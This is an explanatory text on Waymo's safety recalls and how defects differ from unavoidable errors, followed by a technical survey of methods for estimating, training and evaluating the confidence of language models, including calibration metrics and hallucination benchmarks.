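In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive past. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo car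 was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

This error was avoidable, because the cars were already stopping for the bus, and remaining there was possible and legally required. It is harder to tell whether the error was a malfunction or a functional insufficiency. The designers had given the cars two aims and let the wrong one take priority, which looks like an insufficient specification. But if the specification did require cars to wait until the lights stopped flashing, the August release contained a software error. Only someone with Waymo's specification could tell which it was. The repair is the same either way, and in November Waymo changed the software so that waiting for the bus came first.

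In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that if the behaviour behind the incidents was new, the miles Waymo's cars had driven on earlier software were no guide to their safety around school buses. According to Waymo's filing, the behaviour first appeared with the August release. An error count should therefore restart after any release that affects the behaviour being counted.

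Incidents continued after the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026 the regulator opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix. The agency will investigate whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

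The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. The cars ran the faulty software for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA keeps the real total confidential, but suppose there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year. The monthly rate would have fallen from five to about two, even with two-thirds of the incidents coming after the fix. Outsiders would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Koopman adds that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how closely buses are monitored.

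The later incidents may also have had other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026, in which a car passed a bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

A clearer case of functional insufficiency occurred in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The car's estimate was good enough, but its action was wrong. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so it narrowed the cars' use by keeping them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

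The freeway recalls show how hard redesign can be. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed the software for giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, for failing to recognise the construction zone, or for both. These problems need different fixes, because better recognition will not stop a car that recognises the zone and enters it anyway. As with robots that pass the same object, the seven cars' errors are also unlikely to be independent, so counting them separately may be misleading.

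Waymo changed both the recognition and the priorities, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

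On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would usually assume that the last instruction still applied. This was also a functional insufficiency if a design that remembered the instruction would have avoided the collision. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

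On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The company said the child had minor injuries. Once the child appeared, the car may have had no way to avoid the collision. But NHTSA (2026) notes that it happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A more cautious design might have approached more slowly. Whether investigators judge the collision unavoidable may therefore depend on whether they start from the moment the child appeared or from half a minute earlier.

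### One legal word for different failures

Under US recall law, all the failures for which Waymo recalled vehicles are "defects". The law covers defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts and materials, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a recall by showing that nothing broke. In its filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. This figure makes sense because the cars shared the same insufficiency, but the public cannot tell from it how often a car would misbehave.

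The law has good reason to ignore the difference between a malfunction and a functional insufficiency. A child getting off a school bus is in the same danger whether the car has a software error or a badly chosen priority, and the manufacturer is the one that can correct either. A law that covered only malfunctions would also reward vague specifications, since a company that never specified what its cars should do around school buses could argue that they had not malfunctioned.

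The difference also matters when judging the remedy. A mechanic who replaces a cracked part can check that the crack is gone, but when a company retrains its software to recognise construction zones, only later driving will show how much the error rate has fallen. The word "remedy" suggests that the problem is gone, as with the cracked part. Waymo left the recall form's space for the cause of the defect empty in all three filings, although it gave some explanation elsewhere for the school-bus and construction-zone failures. Regulators could keep the single legal category and still require companies to state the cause, along with the error rate before and after the fix.

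The law has to distinguish defects from unavoidable errors. No vehicle could be legal if every collision proved a defect, but blaming every collision on bad luck would make recalls impossible.

### When uncertainty becomes an excuse

Critics may object that the category of unavoidable error gives companies a ready excuse. Streets are unpredictable, so a company can describe almost any accident as an unavoidable result of operating in an open environment. It can also excuse errors by comparing its cars with human drivers. Waymo said that its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and declined to suspend service near schools in Austin. Koopman roughly estimated that its record there was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Even if Waymo was right, a low error rate may justify keeping the cars on the road, but it doesn't make each error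 unavoidable. A car that has stopped for a bus and then passes it illegally has made an avoidable error.

The company should have to prove that an error was unavoidable. It should be able to show what information the system had, how confident it was, and why stopping, slowing down or asking for help would have been worse on average. It should also have stated beforehand how often it expected such errors, because without a prediction any number of accidents can look like bad luck. The defence should weaken each time the same kind of error happens again. Engineers may not have considered a closed lane at first, but after a few incidents it is a known and unsafe situation, and the company has to redesign the car or keep it away from closed lanes.

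Taken too far, this reply would mean that no error is unavoidable, since a company can always prevent its cars' mistakes by not running them. But Waymo reports that its cars have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do. If that is right, replacing all of its trips with human-driven ones would injure more pedestrians. Keeping the cars away from schools for a few hours a day is a much smaller restriction. Suspending service would cost the company money, but children bear most of the risk if it continues, and Koopman asks whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions.

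## Getting a confidence estimate from the system

To show that an error was unavoidable, a company needs a record of how confident its system was at the time. Developers can get that figure in several ways, depending largely on how much of the system they can see. A hospital that rents a chatbot over the internet may see only the text it produces, while the company that trained the chatbot can read every number inside it.

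| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Its text | A few words | Nearly the same high figure every time |
| Agreement among samples | Its text, many times over | Several more answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each word | Almost none | Changes with the wording of the prompt |
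| Probe | Internal activity, and questions with known answers | Almost none | Unreliable far from those questions |
| Ensemble | Several trained models | One run per model | Reflects how the engineers trained the models |
| Conformal prediction | Any confidence score, and past cases with known answers | Almost none | Loses its guarantee when conditions change |

### Asking the model

When asking a question, a developer can also ask for the probability that the answer is correct and read the number from the reply. This method is called verbalized confidence, and it works with any chatbot.

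*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than the models' output probabilities, often halving the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Asking for several guesses before the confidence figure often helped further. But many companies did not release output probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with an estimate based on how often the model gave the same answer when asked a question ten times.

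Later results are mixed. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with output probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for output probabilities. A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

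Small models often state almost the same confidence whatever the question. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model from Google. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57.2% correctly.

Such figures barely help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random figures score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, while Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.554.

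### Sampling several answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a developer can ask the same question ten times and see how often the answers agree. Counting identical replies would understate agreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure agreement in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the steps:

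1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Have another language model check, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other. If both do, put them in the same group. "Born on 3 July" implies "born in July", but not the reverse, so those two stay apart.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

If six of ten answers are 3 July, three are 15 June and one is 1 January, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten are 3 July, it is 0. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing them takes more.

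The method suits questions like when Adam Kalai's birthday is, where a model that hasn't learned the date gives a different one each time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for these arbitrary errors, which are only some of the errors language models make.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and always wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Ten samples give ten identical answers to each question, so the entropy is 0 for both. More samples would not help, because any score based only on agreement would be the same for both questions.

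*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary from sample to sample become rarer, but errors that repeat in every sample do not. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, quotes the paper's results for semantic entropy with fifteen samples, which had an AUROC of 0.88 for the varying errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for the repeated ones.

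On hard questions, a model can often repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI models, 50 per question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The students had not recorded the model version, so Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a version from April 2025. On average, 89% of its answers to a question agreed, but the majority answer was right on only 48% of the questions. Some of the agreement in the main study arose because the models tended to choose options in certain positions in the list. Developers can detect this by shuffling the options.

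When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers are more likely to be the same. Althoubi tested Qwen3, an open model that can run with its reasoning switched on or off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller Qwen3 model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. But reasoning also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7, and majority voting was about as useful overall as it was without reasoning. For a developer who uses agreement as a confidence score, the remaining errors are therefore harder to spot.

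### Reading output probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is "3 July", and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and then "July" a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45. Long answers get low probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is √0.45, or about 0.67. The model computes the token probabilities anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation if the company releases them.

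The result is the probability of a particular wording in a particular context, which is different from the probability that the answer is right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability of each answer while changing only the text before it. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability.

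The change of context also affected how well the output probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, their average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. In 8 of the 20, the change reversed which method discriminated better, by a clear margin. This may explain why studies that compare the two methods contradict one another. Developers who want to rank answers should read the probabilities after the prompt that produced the answers, which gave the better ranking in all 20 combinations. Probabilities read this way were also overconfident in all 20, so developers should not treat them as the actual chance that an answer is correct.

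Turning on a model's reasoning can reverse what its answer probability indicates. In one comparison by Althoubi, a higher probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when the same model's reasoning was on.

### Training a probe on internal activity

A language model computes thousands of numbers in each of its layers before it chooses a token. A probe is a small program that estimates from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the numbers at a chosen layer and token, and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then fits a weight to each recorded number so that the weighted sum, converted to a probability, predicts whether the answer is right. Once built, the probe adds only one small calculation for each new question.

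Cacioli compared ways of predicting when Gemma 3 4B's answers were wrong. A probe of the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.805, against 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token and 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. The probe's AUROC varied by layer, from 0.619 in the first layer to 0.837 in the middle of the network. The model therefore held information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

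The same comparison lists a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples. That score is based on how many samples match the answer key, so no system could compute it in use. Without the key, a system can only check whether its sampled answers match one another.

### Comparing several models

To build an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting values and measure how much their predictions differ. Engineers expect the copies to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where they don't, so many use disagreement as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training and running five copies takes about five times as much computation as training and running one.

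Young shows that disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead. In the earlier example of two regions, where labels in region 1 match a hidden bit 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.531 bits no matter how long a model trains on data from region 0. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The best forecast without knowing the hidden bit is 50-50, and every well-trained network learns to make it. The networks then agree, and an engineer who treats agreement as a sign of knowledge would conclude that there was nothing left to learn.

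Disagreement can also be too high. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and each copy ends up at one near its starting values. For linear models, Young proves that

variance of the copies' predictions = α² × ‖Px‖²

where α is the spread of the starting values and Px is the part of the new input x about which the training data contain no information. If the true parameters have a spread of τ, the correct variance is τ² × ‖Px‖². An engineer who chooses starting values with three times the right spread will therefore get nine times the right variance, without any change in the data.

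Young's proofs cover two extreme cases, and practical ensembles fall between them. Earlier research showed that ensembles can measure uncertainty correctly if engineers choose starting values that match what they believed before seeing the data and adapt the training accordingly, but few engineers do this.

Developers can also compare models from different companies. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that the errors one model repeats every time often differ from another's, and that these errors were much easier to detect when a probe also used a second model's internal activity. But models can share errors. In a small exploratory test, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

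### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any of these scores and returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. It needs past cases with known answers, but no access to the model beyond the score.

Suppose the company with the delivery robots wants sets that contain the right category at least 80% of the time. It takes nine past objects that a person has identified, and looks up the probability that the robot's classifier gave to the right category for each. From highest to lowest, the nine figures are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 25% and 10%. The company then picks out the figure at rank

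k = (n + 1) × target rate, rounded up

where n is the number of past cases. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-highest figure is 25%. From now on, the robot's set includes every category to which the classifier gives at least 25%. If a new object gets 50% for "bag", 30% for "bin" and 20% for "dog", the set is "bag or bin". If it gets 70%, 20% and 10%, the set is just "bag". A robot could use a set with more than one category as a cue to ask for help.

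The guarantee follows from counting. We can rank the new object together with the nine old ones by the probability that the classifier gave to each one's right category. If nothing distinguishes the new object from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set contains the new object's right category if the object ranks eighth or higher, which happens 8 times in 10. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or bad, but a bad classifier will produce large sets that are of little use.

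The argument assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally probable. This assumption fails if the company collects its nine objects in summer and uses the threshold in snow, or collects them on shopping streets and then sends the robots past building works. If the company left plastic sheets out of its past cases because they fit no category, the guarantee does not cover them either, since no set can contain a category that the classifier lacks. Open environments keep producing situations unlike anything in the company's records, and conformal prediction gives no protection against them.

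The 80% is also an average over all objects. If 80% of objects are bags, sets that are right for 95% of bags and only 20% of other objects are still right 80% of the time overall. Nine past cases are too few. The guarantee averages over all the groups of nine cases that the company might have collected, and there is about a 7% chance that the threshold from a particular group will give sets that are right less than 60% of the time. With 1,000 past cases, the true rate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

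Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. Developers can build a set of candidate answers by sampling from the model, but that set cannot include a right answer that the model never produces.

### How language models produce stated confidence

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the model might compute a figure then, or it might retrieve one it computed while answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for retrieval. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and focused on the model's activity at the line break directly after the answer. Because a language model processes text in order, this activity cannot depend on a later request for a confidence rating.

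In one experiment, the researchers added a pattern typical of high-confidence answers to the activity at the line break, and the stated confidence rose. A low-confidence pattern lowered it, and the same change one token later had no effect. In another experiment, they copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

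Kumaran and colleagues also cut connections inside the model. With a short prompt, cutting an irrelevant connection changed about 10% of the confidence ratings. Blocking the point where the model produces its rating from reading the question and answer had no more effect than that, but blocking it from reading the line break after the answer changed up to 21%. The model therefore appears to form an estimate as it finishes the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it on request. Because the effects were partial, they describe this as the main route, but not necessarily the only one. They found similar patterns in a smaller Qwen model and, for most of the tests, in a reasoning model.

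The stored estimate contains more than the output probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence was still the worse signal, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

Other researchers have looked for what makes the confidence figure too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two models with about 3 billion parameters had answered wrongly but confidently. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and asked for a confidence rating again. They focused on cases where the right answer made the model much less confident, and traced which components caused the difference. A small group of components in the middle and later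 layers caused most of the effect, and largely the same group was responsible on three question sets.

Adjusting ten of these components reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11 for the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 for the Llama model. Lowering every confidence estimate by the same amount would also shrink an overconfident model's gap, so these results do not show that either model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

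A system may also need to judge whether it can answer before it tries, for instance to decide whether to search the web. Psychologists call a person's sense of being able to recall something a "feeling of knowing". In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In Qwen models of several sizes, this judgement depended most on activity about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier research had located the recall of facts about one-third of the way through.

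If a model's knowledge and its judgement of what it knows are partly separate, training could change the knowledge without updating the judgement. Fu and colleagues taught new facts to seven models. All seven became more accurate, but six became worse at judging which of their answers were right. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance. Training the judgement after teaching the facts repaired the damage in all the affected models and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A developer who updates a model's knowledge should therefore expect to redo its confidence estimates.

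### Training a model to be calibrated

Instead of extracting a better estimate from a finished model, developers can train the model to state one. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward must make honest confidence the best policy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe one that does:

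reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p. The model also gains by raising p, so it has no incentive to give answers it can safely predict will be wrong.

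A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability of being right gives the lowest average penalty. Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the squared penalty averages 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it would average 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

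Even with the right reward, training can fail because the model rarely states low confidence. Wang and colleagues examined three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model generates, and the researchers prove that the training signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, its calibration improved but its discrimination did not. The trained model's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

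Their remedy is a preparatory stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a target confidence. For a right answer, the target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%. For a wrong answer, it is halfway between the success rate and 0%. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers a target of 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target. It learns the confidence figures from all of them, but the reasoning only from right answers. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods.

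Cacioli first trained Gemma 3 4B using only questions that the model usually got right. Almost every confidence target was therefore high, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model then stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli describes this second attempt, which was not part of the original plan, as exploratory.

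In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 open-weight models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with some topics held back for testing. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73, though a trained model may still be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

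To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency was

1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others has an accuracy of 1% and a consistency of 0.88.

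The predictions followed accuracy on arithmetic, where test questions closely resembled the training questions, and consistency on science and medicine, where test topics were less familiar. One model trained and tested on medical questions greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved steadily from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less like the training data.

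Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency is the best general signal a model has, because training on text that contains errors can entrench a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their models were small, answered without reasoning, and could no longer answer questions after calibration training, so a working system would need a separate copy to judge its answers. If larger models behave the same way, calibration training will help most on questions like those the developers already have, and on unfamiliar questions in an open environment it will miss errors the model makes repeatedly, as sampling does.

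## Checking whether the estimate can be trusted

However a system produces its confidence figures, a developer can test them against its results on cases with known answers. Calibration is only part of that test, because two perfectly calibrated systems can differ greatly in usefulness.

Suppose system A states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. System B states 95% confidence on half its cases and 45% on the other half, and is right at those rates. B is therefore also right 70% of the time overall, and both systems are calibrated. But a hospital using B could send the 45% cases to a doctor, while a hospital using A could not tell from the stated confidence which cases to send.

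### Three measures and what they leave out

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each, and compares average confidence with accuracy in every bin:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i and n is the total. ECE is 0 for both A and B, so it doesn't measure discrimination. It also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

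The choice of bins affects the ECE, and wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a system states 62% confidence on half its answers and gets 50% of them right, and states 68% on the other half and gets 80% right. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, both confidence and accuracy average 65%, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the ECE is 0.12. Small samples can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a bin holds 20 answers at 70% confidence, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.08 between confidence and accuracy, even in a perfectly calibrated system.

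The Brier score, which developers also use as a penalty in training, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better. A calibrated answer at confidence p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which gives

A: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

B: ½ × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.1475

B scores better because it separates its cases. In general,

Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + calibration error − discrimination

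where the calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence, and discrimination is the variance of those success rates. For B, the three terms are 0.21, 0 and 0.0625.

A single number for all three can mislead, so Brier scores are a poor way to compare the calibration of systems with different accuracies. A system that always claims certainty but is right only 90% of the time scores 0.10, which is better than B. A system that guesses at random among four options and states 25% scores 0.1875, which is better than A.

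The curve of error against coverage shows how a system's error rate changes as it answers a smaller share of cases, keeping those it is most confident about. At full coverage, A and B are both wrong 30% of the time. B's error rate falls to about 22% at 75% coverage and 5% at 50%, while A's stays at 30% because A can only choose cases at random. The curve uses confidence figures only to rank cases, so it would stay the same if B halved all its figures, even though they would then be badly wrong.

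| Measure | System A | System B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1475 | Whether a good score comes from accuracy, calibration or discrimination |
| Error at 50% coverage | 30% | 5% | Whether the stated figures are correct |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | Whether the stated figures are correct |

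### How well language models know when they are wrong

*ConfidenceBench*, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, used the Brier score to compare 15 leading models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four groups: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times, giving a probability with each answer.

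Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini was also the most accurate, at 82.7%. The researchers' conclusion that Gemini was not the best calibrated is doubtful, because the two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and the Brier score measures more than calibration.

The comparison with a human volunteer is more informative. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence on every question would have given a score of 0.208, so varying the confidence improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10. The same calculation for Gemini gives an improvement of only 0.04, from 0.143. The volunteer seems to have had a better idea of which answers were wrong, though this is only one person.

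Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who states 25% confidence. This alone doesn't show bad calibration, since system A would also score worse than that. But a calibrated system can't have an expected score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is strong evidence of miscalibration. On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The researchers call this underconfidence, but the answer options may also have contained hints that the models used without recognising them.

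Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) followed a preregistered plan to test 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. This nine-point average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models.

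The researchers created LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

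Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any general tendency to overstate confidence. If confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models were mainly better at judging how good their guesses were, since the guesses themselves were only slightly better. Their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 52.8% for the chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The overconfidence of Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, rose almost one for one with difficulty because its confidence barely changed as the questions got harder.

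Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which reduced the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Neither study tests whether a model knows when to decline. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the measures are

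net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 8/10, or 80%. A second model answers 20 correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 64, for a rate of 16/80, or 20%. The second model has the lower rate but makes twice as many false statements. When it answers, it is wrong 44% of the time, compared with 8% for the first.

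Real results show the same thing. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured, 67.2%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, or about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. The lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking that month was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

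An accurate model can still reduce its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four percentage points higher.

Scores have risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The best score was 4.8. The latest version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, omits questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on it, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. These rounded figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

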